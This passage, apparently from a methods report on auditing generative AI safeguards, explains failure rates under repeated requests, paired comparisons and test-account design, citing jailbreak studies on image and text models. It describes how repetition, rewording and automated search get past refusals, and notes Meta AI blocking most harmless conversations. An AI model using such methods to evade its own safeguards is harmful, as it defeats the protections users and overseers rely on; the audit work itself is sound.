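The significance tests in the health study show that the differences between tools were larger than chance would produce. That conclusion is safe for a gap as large as 0% to 98%. The margin of error matters more for smaller gaps, and it is wider than it would be for 1,000 independent requests because many requests shared a prompt.

### One product name, several failure rates

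In the same week that the Brennan Center praised ChatGPT, NewsGuard published nearly the opposite result. Its *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) gives a failure rate of 80% for ChatGPT Images 2.5, the image generator OpenAI released in September. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026), NewsGuard requested one compromising picture of each of 20 congressional candidates, ten from each party, and the tool produced 16 of the pictures.

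Infobae suggests two explanations for the different results. The Brennan Center had used the standard version of ChatGPT and asked for scenes of election fraud, while NewsGuard tested the newest generator and asked for named people. OpenAI's cartoon policy covers pictures of election interference but does not clearly cover a candidate at a party with a notorious criminal, so both results can be correct.

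These results are also almost the reverse of what CCDH found in 2024, when ChatGPT Plus blocked every picture of a candidate but failed in 55% of the voting runs. The difference may be partly due to the people chosen, since a filter is more likely to recognise a president than a candidate for Congress. Still, someone who relied on the 2024 audit in October 2026 would have wrongly expected more failures on voting requests than on pictures of candidates.

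In OpenAI's own tests, Images 2.5 produced a forbidden picture for about 1% of prompts, compared with 80% in NewsGuard's test. OpenAI used a large set of prompts on many subjects, while NewsGuard used 20 prompts on one subject. If the safeguards are weak only for less famous politicians, that weakness would barely raise the failure rate in a broad test but would produce a high rate in a test focused on those politicians.

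Results can also differ between modes of the same product on the same day. Many chatbots have a fast mode and a slower one that works through a request before answering. In the first round of Brennan Center tests, ChatGPT's slower mode would not produce a fake Homeland Security memo unless it was marked as fictional, but the fast mode produced one without the mark. By October OpenAI had closed this gap, and the fast mode drew a cartoon while the slower one refused. A report that names only ChatGPT, and not the mode tested, omits a detail that changed the result in these tests.

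Newer versions are not reliably safer, either. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that researchers at the security firm White Circle found attack success rates had risen from 9.5% to 20.7% between two versions of Google's image tool and from 3.3% to 7.8% between two of OpenAI's. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an old failure rate is an upper limit on the current one. Auditors need to report the date, version, mode and route of access with each rate, and measure the rate again when any of these changes. Jacob Shapiro, one of Greene's co-authors, has called for continuing public-interest audits of widely used systems, partly because companies have no duty to disclose their policies on such content.

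### Telling a change from chance

An unchanged tool can give different results when an audit is repeated. Suppose a tool produces a forbidden picture half the time it receives a certain prompt and refuses the other half. A tester who sends the prompt once in April and once in October, with no change to the safeguards in between, has a 25% chance of getting a refusal and then a picture, which looks like a weakened safeguard. There is also a 25% chance of getting a picture and then a refusal, which looks like an improvement. In total, the tester has a 50% chance of getting results that wrongly suggest the safeguards changed.

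Sending the prompt five times in each month makes such mistakes less likely. An unchanged tool of this kind would go from no failures in April to five out of five in October in only about one in a thousand comparisons. Smaller changes are still ambiguous, because the number of failures would rise by two or more, for instance from one to three, about 17% of the time. Meta AI's fake executive order is therefore weak evidence. Several refusals in April followed by several completed documents in October would have been much more convincing.

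Testing many prompts can make up for sending each one only once when the question is about the tool as a whole. Greene and colleagues sent each prompt once a week, but the increase of about 250 blocked prompts out of 400 at Stability AI was too large to plausibly be chance. The same data would support very few claims about individual prompts at OpenAI, where most blocked prompts got through in other weeks. OpenAI's overall rate also varied enough to mislead an auditor, who could have tested in a week with 15% blocked, returned in a week with 20% blocked, and reported that blocking had risen by a third.

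One inexpensive check is to run the whole test twice within the first few days. The difference between the two runs gives a rough idea of how much the results vary when the product has probably not changed. A later rerun has to show a clearly larger difference before anyone credits or blames the company for it.

Reruns also work only if the prompts stay the same, and prompts about the news go out of date. In November 2024, Greene and colleagues were still sending prompts about Democrats whom Harris had passed over as a running mate in August. They suggest replacing old headlines during a study while keeping the mix of topics constant. But new prompts may be easier or harder for a safeguard to catch, so a change in the rate could come from the prompts instead of the tool. An auditor can avoid this by repeating some of the original prompts in every round and measuring change only on those.

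## What does a failure rate mean when requests are repeated?

A failure rate can describe a single request or a series of requests, and the two rates can differ widely. Suppose a tool fails on 5% of requests. If a user sends each prompt 20 times, the tool might produce forbidden output at least once for most of the prompts, or for only a tenth of them. The result depends on whether the failures are spread across all the prompts or concentrated in a few, and auditors can't tell which if they send each prompt only once.

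### Why the same prompt can give different results

Most generative tools make random choices. An image generator usually starts from random noise and turns it into a picture, so the same prompt gives a new picture each time. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely word. If a language model rewrites the prompt before the image generator uses it, both steps involve chance.

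Safeguards can also give different results when the same request is repeated. An output filter might score one picture just below its threshold and the next just above it, even though the filter hasn't changed. A language model may open one answer with a refusal and the next with an offer to help.

Even settings that should remove the randomness do not always work. Chouldechova and colleagues set a text model to pick the most likely word every time and still got slightly different answers to the same prompt on some runs. They suspected that this happened because of how the software split the model across several graphics chips and rounded its numbers. An auditor of a commercial tool cannot control these details.

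### Two ways to count

The one-shot failure rate is the probability that a single request produces a failure, averaged over prompts. The at-least-one-in-K failure rate is the share of prompts that fail at least once when a tester sends each one K times.

For one prompt, let p be the chance that the safeguard fails on a single request. If the requests are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the others, the chance that the safeguard holds on all K requests is (1 − p)^K, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.05 and K = 20, the chance that it holds every time is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 64%.

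| Chance of failure per request | 5 requests | 20 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A company that wants to know how much forbidden output its tool produces in total needs the one-shot rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) multiplies that rate by the number of requests, so a 7.8% rate means about 7,800 failures per 100,000 requests if users send prompts like those in the test. The at-least-one rate can't give this total, because it counts a prompt that failed 90 times the same as one that failed once. But it is a better measure of the risk from one determined person, who needs only one convincing fake.

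Treating repeated requests as independent is an approximation. Broadwater notes that limits on how fast users can send requests, or temporary conditions on a company's servers, could make neighbouring results similar. The assumption fails completely if a tool bans an account after several forbidden requests, because p then drops to zero for that account.

### Two tools with the same one-shot rate

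Suppose an auditor tests two image tools with the same 1,000 prompts, and both have a one-shot failure rate of 5%. In one, the even tool, every prompt has a 5% chance of failing. In the other, the uneven tool, 100 prompts fail half the time and the other 900 never fail.

If the auditor sends each prompt once, both tools produce about 50 failures and look equally safe. If the auditor sends each prompt 20 times, about 64% of the prompts fail at least once in the even tool, but only about 10% do in the uneven tool. This is because almost all of the uneven tool's 100 weak prompts fail within 20 requests, and the rest of its prompts never fail.

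If a safeguard fails on 5% of single requests, the share of prompts on which it fails at least once in 20 tries could be anywhere from 5% to 64%. The share is 5% if the safeguard always fails on the same 5% of prompts and never on the others, because repeating a request then changes nothing. It is 64% if every prompt has the same 5% chance of causing a failure on each try. Putting an average failure rate into the formula therefore gives the worst case and will usually overstate the effect of repeating requests.

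The company would also need to fix the two tools differently. Its engineers could look for what the 100 weak prompts in the uneven tool have in common. In the even tool, no prompt is worse than any other, so the engineers would have to strengthen the whole safeguard or limit how often people can try.

### Estimating the spread across prompts

Two requests per prompt are enough to tell these tools apart. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 prompts.

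| Failures in two requests | Even tool | Uneven tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 902 prompts | 925 prompts |
| One | 95 prompts | 50 prompts |
| Two | 3 prompts | 25 prompts |

In the even tool, a prompt that has just failed has a 5% chance of failing again, the same as any other prompt. In the uneven tool, the chance is 50%, because only the weak prompts ever fail.

A beta-binomial model uses such counts to estimate how much p varies between prompts. It assumes that each prompt has its own p and that these values follow a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape, and the average p is a/(a + b). When a + b is large, all the prompts have nearly the same p, and when it is small, most have a p close to 0 or 1. The binomial part accounts for chance, since a prompt with a fixed p will still fail more often in some batches of requests than in others.

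The auditor chooses a and b to match the data. For the uneven tool, the average p must be 0.05. The model's chance that a prompt fails again after one failure is (a + 1)/(a + b + 1), which must be 0.5. Solving these two equations gives a = 0.056 and b = 1.056. The predicted chance that a prompt survives K requests without a failure is then

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + K − 1)/(a + b + K − 1),

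and subtracting this from 1 gives the at-least-one-in-K rate. The next table compares the predictions with the uneven tool's true rates, and with what the simple formula gives if the auditor wrongly treats every prompt as having p = 0.05.

| Requests per prompt | Prompts treated as alike | Beta-binomial prediction | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 17.5% | 10% |
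| 100 | 99% | 24.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 33.5% | 10% |

The beta-binomial model is much more accurate than the simple formula, but its error grows as K moves away from the two requests that the auditor made. The beta curve assigns most of the 900 safe prompts a tiny chance of failing, because it has no separate group for prompts that never fail. Over 1,000 requests, those chances add up.

More requests per prompt would expose the problem. With ten requests per prompt, the fitted model predicts that about 47 of the 1,000 prompts will fail exactly once. The uneven tool would produce about one such prompt, because its weak prompts typically fail around five times in ten. An auditor who saw this mismatch should drop the model or extend it to include a group of prompts that never fail.

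Extrapolation can also underestimate the failure rate. A prompt with a 0.1% chance of failing will almost certainly produce no failures in 20 requests, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000. If a tool has many such prompts, no model fitted to 20 requests per prompt can reliably detect them. At large K, the failure rate depends almost entirely on the prompts with the smallest chances of failure, about which an audit collects the least information.

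An auditor can estimate the chance of at least one failure in K requests without a statistical model, as long as K is no larger than the number of requests made per prompt. Suppose a prompt failed twice in 20 requests. A random selection of five of those requests would have a 45% chance of including at least one failure. Averaging this chance over all the prompts gives the at-least-one-in-5 rate. Broadwater found that failure rates stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 requests per prompt. That range is a reasonable guide for estimating the average failure rate, but it is far too few requests to predict what happens in 1,000 attempts.

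### What more repeats change

Broadwater's study is one of the few to repeat identical prompts on a large scale, though it tested text models. Broadwater took 90 prompts from an existing safety benchmark, five from each of 18 categories, and sent each one to four models, first three times and later up to 100 times. In the short round, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B got nearly identical safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In the long round, at the same temperature of zero, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times can hide large differences between models.

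Repetition alone can't explain this result, because an average of three requests per prompt is noisier than an average of 100 but not systematically lower. The scoring also differed somewhat, since the short round gave half credit to responses that neither complied with a harmful request nor clearly refused it. But applying the same rule to the long round would still leave Gemma with only about 0.88. Something else probably changed between the rounds, perhaps in the judging.

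More repeats lower the share of prompts with a perfect record, as the formula predicts. That share fell for all four models in the long round because each prompt had more chances to fail, not because the safeguards got worse.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Most of the GPT-OSS failures were gibberish, which few safeguard auditors would count. Under Broadwater's strictest definition, which counts only harmful responses, the failure rates were 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS.

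### When a comparison mixes the two rates

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, a text model from Meta, had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an established method. Huang's team collected 392 responses to each prompt for their own attack, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a program to pick the most promising one. For the established method, they collected one response per prompt. If a safeguard had a 1% chance of failing on each request, it would fail at least once in 392 requests 98% of the time, so comparing the two percentages reveals little about which attack is better.

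Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses to each of the 100 prompts under every setting. The one-shot failure rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts that failed at least once in 49 responses rose as the settings made responses more random. A higher temperature lowered p for many prompts but raised it from almost zero to slightly more for others. This made the model more like the even tool, with the same average failure rate but far more prompts that could eventually fail.

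Researchers also tested plain repetition by sending 160 prompts from another study to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, unchanged, at a very high temperature. The model's safeguards failed at least once on 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts. The studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but sophisticated attacks clearly need to be compared with simple repetition to show how much they add.

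But the 83% is a poor guide to how often safeguards fail. Many of the 160 prompts contained no forbidden request, including one about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten prompts on political activities. The result also comes from an old text model on an unusually random setting, so it can't be applied to image or voice tools.

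### One forbidden image in three

Even a small K causes confusion. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) reported that OpenAI's image generators had produced forbidden sexual content in 13% of attempts, and Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* also wrote of about 13% of attempts. The figure comes from White Circle, whose researchers calculated it as a share of prompts, not of attempts. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) sent each prompt three times and recorded a failure if any of the three images broke the rule.

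The one-shot rate could be anywhere from a third of the published figure, if only one image in each failing set of three was forbidden, to the full figure, if all three were. The ranges below use these two limits. The published rates include only failures that people confirmed.

| Model | At least one failure in three | Possible one-shot rate |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 13.3% | 4.4% to 13.3% |
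| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 9.5% | 3.2% to 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 3.3% | 1.1% to 3.3% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues report results by prompt and by image for one run of an older attack method on a test system. Five of the 75 prompts, or 6.7%, produced at least one forbidden image, but only 2.9% of the images were forbidden.

White Circle's rates also depend on how its program searched, because it did not use a fixed set of prompts. The program first looked for approaches that worked and then spent its remaining requests on the best ones. On DALL·E 3, the rate was 5.2% during the search and 13.3% afterwards. These figures show what a capable attacker can achieve with about 4,000 requests.

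White Circle counted failures the same way for newer models, according to EURweb. The rates of 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1 and 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare could therefore correspond to one-shot rates as low as 6.9% and 2.6%.

### How little a few refusals prove

In July 2026, the security firm Mindgard told the news site Axios that a simple prompt made Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, produce sexual and violent images. A video showed the prompt still working that weekend. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when its journalists tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

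Both accounts can be true. Axios does not give the number of attempts, but suppose it was five. A prompt that works 20% of the time would still be refused five times in a row in about a third of such tests. A tester needs 59 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that a prompt works less than 5% of the time, and 299 to be equally confident that it works less than 1% of the time.

Mindgard's reply is equally weak evidence because it gives no number of attempts. "Eventually" could mean the fourth attempt or the four-hundredth, and a video of one success shows only that p was above zero when it was recorded. SpaceXAI may also have blocked the prompt between the video and the journalists' test. Dated counts of attempts and successes from both sides would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

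### Repeating, rewording and continuing a conversation

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K applies when the tester repeats the same request in a new conversation each time. Because the requests are identical, p stays the same unless the company alters the tool. In CCDH's voice audit, Invideo AI changed its response after a tester repeated a request this way.

Each rewording of a request has its own chance of getting past a safeguard. If the safeguard fails on three wordings 1%, 5% and 50% of the time, the chance that it fails on at least one is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.50), or 53%, and nearly all of that comes from the last wording. Sending the first wording three times would give only a 3% chance. In CCDH's image audit, edited prompts produced 11 failures on ChatGPT Plus, and repeating the plain ones might have produced none.

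Testers also tend to choose the next wording after seeing how the last one failed. The at-least-one rate then depends partly on their skill, so another tester with the same number of attempts could get a very different result. Repeating identical prompts helps show how much results vary by chance. In Greene and colleagues' study, some of the apparent effect of rewording at OpenAI was probably chance, since identical prompts also got different results from week to week.

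Within a conversation, the tool receives the earlier messages along with each new one. An earlier refusal may make another more likely, or the earlier messages may make a forbidden request look harmless. The chance of failure can change with every message, so multiplying the chances as if the messages were independent gives the wrong answer. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) used conversations of several turns to test ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. The natural unit in such an audit is the whole conversation, so K should count fresh conversations. Ten conversations of five messages each give K = 10, and the auditor should report the number of messages separately.

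## What does pairing or matching requests show?

Pairing shows how much one feature, such as the tool, its version or the person named in the prompt, changes the failure rate. The two requests in a matched pair differ only in that feature. Some prompts are much harder for a safeguard to catch than others, and pairing keeps those differences out of the comparison, so an auditor needs fewer requests to detect a gap. The result still applies only to prompts like those tested. If all the prompts are too easy or too hard to catch, an audit can miss a real gap between two tools, and the choice of difficulty can even reverse their ranking.

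### Which pairs are useful

| What differs within the pair | What a gap in failures measures |
|---|---|
| The tool | Which tool's safeguards hold better on these prompts |
| The version | The effect of an update |
| The route, app or API | Whether results from one route apply to the other |
| The person named | Whether protection depends on who the person is |
| The kind of account | Whether age or subscription, for instance, changes the safeguards |
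| Forbidden or harmless content | Whether the tool can tell the two apart |

Sending the same prompt to two tools is the simplest design, but it is easy to spoil. In CCDH's image audit, the requests no longer matched after the researchers edited the prompts differently for each tool.

Changing only the name in a request is hard because the people named also differ in other ways. Greene and colleagues swapped politicians' names into some of their headlines, which kept the rest of the wording constant. But fame affects how well filters work, and an image generator was probably trained on more photographs of a president than of a city councillor. If a tool fails more often for women than for men, the auditor needs to compare women and men of similar fame before attributing the gap to sex.

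Pairing a harmful request with a similar harmless one shows whether a tool refuses too much. For example, "a news photo of Mayor Smith in handcuffs outside city hall" could be paired with "a news photo of Mayor Smith shaking hands outside city hall". A tool that refuses only the first has distinguished between them. If it refuses both, its failure rate is zero, but it also blocks a picture that a local newspaper could legitimately need. For a voice tool, the paired requests could use the same script and differ in whether the speaker has agreed to the cloning.

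In *Online Harms AI Audit*, published by the Media Ecosystem Observatory at McGill University, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) found that Meta AI failed in only 3 of 60 test conversations. But it also blocked 87% of the conversations outright, often at a harmless opening message, and locked the account for 24 hours. The researchers did not score refusals of harmless requests, so nobody can tell from the audit how much of the low failure rate came from blocking nearly everything.

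### Keeping the two halves alike

Auditors should send both requests in a pair at the same time, or within minutes of each other. An auditor who tested one politician's name on Stability AI just before its sudden change in October 2024, and another's just after, would have found a large gap that had nothing to do with the politicians.

When one account has to send both requests, the order matters. A forbidden request may earn the account a warning, which may lead the tool to refuse the harmless request that follows. If the forbidden request always goes first, this makes the tool look more restrictive than it is. Tossing a coin to decide which request in each pair goes first spreads the effect over both kinds of request. This makes the results a little noisier, but the order no longer biases them in one direction.

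Auditors also need to start a fresh session for each request, so that earlier messages can't affect the response. A fresh session does not clear the data the company has stored about the account, so auditors have to control for that separately.

### Working out the difference

Suppose an auditor sends 100 prompts once each to tool A and tool B. Tool A fails on 30 and tool B on 20.

| | B fails | B holds | Total |
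|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A holds | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The gap is 10 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling, depends on the prompts where the tools disagree. With b prompts failing only on A, c failing only on B, and n prompts in total, it is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The standard error here is √(15 + 5 − 1)/100, or about 4.4 points. An auditor who ignored the pairing and treated the two tools' results as unrelated would get √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100), or about 6.1 points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice the standard error, so the paired interval for the true gap runs from about 1 to 19 points, while the unpaired interval includes zero.

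Pairing improves precision here because the two tools often fail on the same prompts. Both fail on 15 prompts. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on about 6, and pairing would gain nothing. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction in variance "free" because it requires no extra requests. Without pairing, an auditor in this example would need almost twice as many prompts to reach the same precision.

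Researchers can use McNemar's test to check whether a gap like this could be due to chance. The test uses only the 20 prompts on which the tools disagreed. If neither tool were more likely to fail, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, equally likely to go against A or B. Twenty tosses split 15 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 4% of the time, so the exact test gives p = 0.04. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.10.

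Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a variant called mid-p because the exact test is too cautious. Mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed result, and gives a p-value of 0.027 here. Either version is reasonable if the auditor chooses it before seeing the data.

The 80 prompts on which the tools agreed affect the size of the gap but not the p-value. If the same 20 disagreements had come from 1,000 prompts, p would still be 0.04, but the gap would be only 1 point. An auditor should therefore report the gap and its margin of error along with the test result.

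### Several requests per prompt

With several requests per prompt, the auditor first calculates the gap for each prompt. If a prompt fails on four of five requests to A and one of five to B, its gap is 60 percentage points. The overall gap is the average of these gaps, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

A sign-flipping test can replace McNemar's test. The auditor randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each prompt's gap, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often chance produces an average at least as far from zero as the real one. With one request per prompt, this gives the same answer as McNemar's exact test, apart from small errors due to the random flips.

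Counting the five requests for each prompt as five separate pairs would be a mistake. If every prompt in the example above gave the same result all five times, the disagreements would be 75 to 25, and McNemar's test would give a p-value below one in a million, even though the repeats had added no information about other prompts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, avoids this problem by resampling whole groups of related answers.

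Comparing many tools requires another adjustment. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and about two would show a statistically significant gap at the 5% level even if all ten tools were equally safe. A mixed model, which gives each prompt its own baseline difficulty, can test all the tools at once. For two tools, this test amounts to checking whether the 95% interval for the paired gap excludes zero, according to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026).

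Repeating the requests also shows how much of the disagreement is chance, since a rather different 15 prompts might fail only on A the next day. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which applies the whole analysis to two samples from the same model. If the analysis finds a gap between them, the method is faulty.

### What matched comparisons of app and API have found

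Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, used this logic to compare ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's API, both running GPT-5.3 Instant. They took 401 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (several areas of safety). They sent each question by each route three times with web search on and three times with it off, which gave 4,812 responses within one week. Each website request ran in its own isolated browser session, with no account or history.

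With search off, the website's answers were 2.8 points less accurate on BBQ and 2.6 points less accurate on SafetyBench. With search on, they were 3.8 points more accurate on SafetyBench. The researchers then counted how often two answers to the same question disagreed. These are the results with search off.

| Benchmark | Two API answers | Two website answers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 8.9% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
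| SafetyBench | 4.3% | 8.2% | 10.3% |

Most of the disagreement between the routes would have appeared even if the route had stayed the same. But the extra disagreement was larger than chance would explain, and it persisted when search was on.

This is good evidence that the routes differ but poor evidence about safeguards, because choosing the right answer to a question about safety is a different task from refusing a forbidden request. SafetyBench produced no refusals on either route, and BBQ produced six, on four questions. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail is useless if people can get past it by resubmitting a question. Three of the four BBQ questions fit that concern, since each drew a refusal in only one of three attempts on a given route, but six refusals are too few to support a general claim about ChatGPT's safeguards.

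Steel and colleagues tested refusals directly, using an automated tester that pursued ten goals in English and French, three times each, in conversations of up to 20 turns. The counts below were calculated from their percentages.

| Product | Failures through API | Failures on website | Model on the two routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 | Different |
| Gemini | 37 of 60 | 40 of 60 | Same in about 60% of website use |
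| Claude | 1 of 60 | 4 of 60 | Same |

Extra safeguards on the website may explain ChatGPT's gap of 23 points, but some or all of it could come from a difference in models. The website mostly used a smaller model than the one tested through the API, and occasionally a more powerful one. The comparison is cleanest for Claude, where the difference of three failures could easily be chance. The API requests also went through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models, and this may have introduced other differences.

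The tester wrote new messages in every conversation, so the pairs matched goals but not prompts. In 27% of the 140 combinations of goal, language, product and route, the repeats included both a failure and a successful refusal. Both the products and the tester contributed to that variation.

The same audit includes a matched comparison of two versions of Gemini. Google released a new model partway through, so the researchers repeated the full set of API tests. Total failures changed little, from 35 of 60 to 37 of 60, because large shifts within small categories offset each other. Failures on goals related to self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those on cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6.

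Both audits concern text, so neither gives a correction that auditors could apply to images or cloned voices. Other text comparisons between APIs and chat interfaces suggest that no general correction exists. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through APIs. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that ChatGPT-4o showed more harmful behaviour through the API, while ChatGPT-5 showed slightly more in the chat interface.

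*Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared protective responses from four models through APIs, consumer apps and voice interfaces. Every model gave medical directives less often in the voice interface, although they were almost universal elsewhere. For three of the providers, the researchers also sent audio through the API, so the switch from text to speech can't explain the difference. An auditor of a spoken assistant should therefore be wary of testing only its API, even with recorded speech.

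### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

Economists argued about paired audits long before anyone used them on AI. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, reanalysed hiring audits that sent matched Black and white testers to the same employers. In 46 of the 241 Washington audits, only the white tester got the job, and in 14 only the Black tester did. Heckman emphasised that both testers got the same result in 75% of the Washington audits and about 86% of those in Chicago and Denver. But in most of those cases neither tester got the job, so they don't show whom the employer would prefer. By McNemar's test, a split of 46 to 14 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

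Heckman's more serious objection, developed with Siegelman in 1993, applies even when the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Researchers can match testers on the qualifications they control, but employers also care about qualities that researchers can't match. If those qualities are better on average in one group, the audit can show a gap even when employers don't discriminate. Heckman and Siegelman showed that such a gap can also appear when the averages are equal but the qualities vary more in one group.

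Suppose an employer hires anyone whose total quality passes a bar. The researchers give both testers the same qualifications. The unmatched qualities average zero in both groups but vary 1.5 times as much in one, the ratio in Heckman's illustration. If those qualities follow a bell curve, the hiring rates are as follows.

| Matched qualifications | Less varied group hired | More varied group hired |
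|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | 16% | 25% |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above the bar | 84% | 75% |

This employer holds everyone to the same standard. If the researchers give applicants weak qualifications, the more varied group does better, because only someone exceptional in other ways can pass. The less varied group does better when the qualifications are strong, because only someone unusually bad in other ways can fail. The researchers' choice of qualifications can therefore create a gap or cancel out real discrimination.

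Sending résumés avoids differences in how testers behave, but employers may still believe that one group varies more in the qualities the study doesn't match. In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, Neumark (2012) proposed deliberately varying the quality of the résumés. When unmatched qualities vary a lot, a better résumé makes less difference to the outcome. Researchers can therefore use the effect of résumé quality in each group to estimate how much the unmatched qualities vary, and use a statistical model to separate that variation from discrimination. The method assumes that employers value the same qualifications equally in both groups.

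Bertrand and Mullainathan sent both stronger and weaker résumés. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. Neumark estimated that a Black-sounding name lowered an applicant's chances of a callback by 3 percentage points before the model allowed for unequal variation, and by 5 to 9 points after. The corrected figures are imprecise, with standard errors of about 4 points, but they are no reason to think that the original study exaggerated discrimination.

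Results from other studies were less robust. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to ten experiments. The housing results held up, but just over half of the hiring estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

### Prompts that are too easy or too hard

The difficulty of the requests plays the same role in an audit of safeguards as the quality of the résumés does in a hiring audit. Suppose two filters score how clearly a request breaks the rules and block anything above the same threshold. Their scores are equal on average, but one filter's scores vary 1.5 times as much. On blatant requests, which average one unit above the threshold, the steadier filter fails 16% of the time and the more erratic one 25%. On subtler requests, which average one unit below it, the steadier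 filter fails 84% of the time and the more erratic one 75%. An auditor who used only blatant requests would rank the filters in the opposite order from one who used only subtle requests.

Each ranking would be correct for the prompts used to produce it, whereas in the hiring case the gap could falsely suggest that an employer was biased. A user who sends blatant requests does get more forbidden output from the erratic tool. But it would be wrong to claim that one tool is safer in general.

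Two tools look alike when both fail every test or both pass every test. Speechify and PlayHT both failed all 40 runs in CCDH's voice audit, so the results can't show whether one would have resisted a more obviously harmful script. Both versions of Gemini failed in 6 of 6 conversations about making intimate deepfakes, so the test could have missed an improvement between them. SafetyBench recorded no refusals, so an auditor can't use its results to tell which of two routes is more likely to refuse.

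McNemar's exact test uses only the prompts on which two tools disagree. The two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.05 unless there are at least six such prompts, even if every disagreement goes the same way. A thousand prompts that both tools always block are therefore less useful for comparing the tools than a few dozen on which they sometimes differ.

Neumark's remedy carries over well to these audits. An auditor can set several levels of prompt difficulty in a small trial, include prompts at each level, and report the gap in failure rates at each one. If tool A fails more often at every level, the ranking doesn't depend much on the mix of prompts. If the order changes between levels, the overall gap would mostly reflect how many prompts the auditor wrote at each level.

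## What do test accounts control, and what may testers lawfully do?

A tool's response can depend on who appears to be asking, so auditors use test accounts to control the user's stated age, country, subscription and history. The law and the company's terms limit what those accounts may request. An auditor who tests election fakes mostly risks losing the accounts, but producing a sexual image of a child is a crime even when done to test a safeguard. The UK has passed a law that could exempt authorised testers, although by early December 2026 the government had apparently not made the regulations needed to put it into practice. An audit's failure rate doesn't cover the kinds of request that auditors leave out.

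### Which account features matter

| Feature | How it can change a response | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age | The tool may apply stricter filters to minors | Fix one age, or assign ages at random to otherwise identical accounts |
| Country | Laws and product features differ | Test from inside the country and record the location of each request |
| Subscription | Paying users may get a different model and higher limits | Buy the same plan for every account, or report each plan separately |
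| Account age | New accounts may face lower limits or closer checks | Open all accounts in the same week and record the dates |
| Saved memory | The tool may use details from earlier conversations | Switch memory off, or give every account the same history |
| Earlier refusals | A run of refusals may lead to warnings or a ban | Limit the requests per account, randomise their order and log every refusal |

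Keeping a feature the same across all test accounts gives a cleaner result, but the result applies to fewer people. If every account belongs to a 30-year-old American on the free plan, the failure rate describes only accounts of that kind. Spreading the accounts over a realistic mix of ages and plans gives a rate for the whole mix, but requires more accounts.

An auditor measures the effect of one feature by assigning it at random, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with names. For example, an auditor could draw lots to decide which 20 of 40 accounts to register as 15-year-olds, register the rest as 30-year-olds, keep everything else the same, and send the same prompts from all 40. If the failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, the stated age caused the difference.

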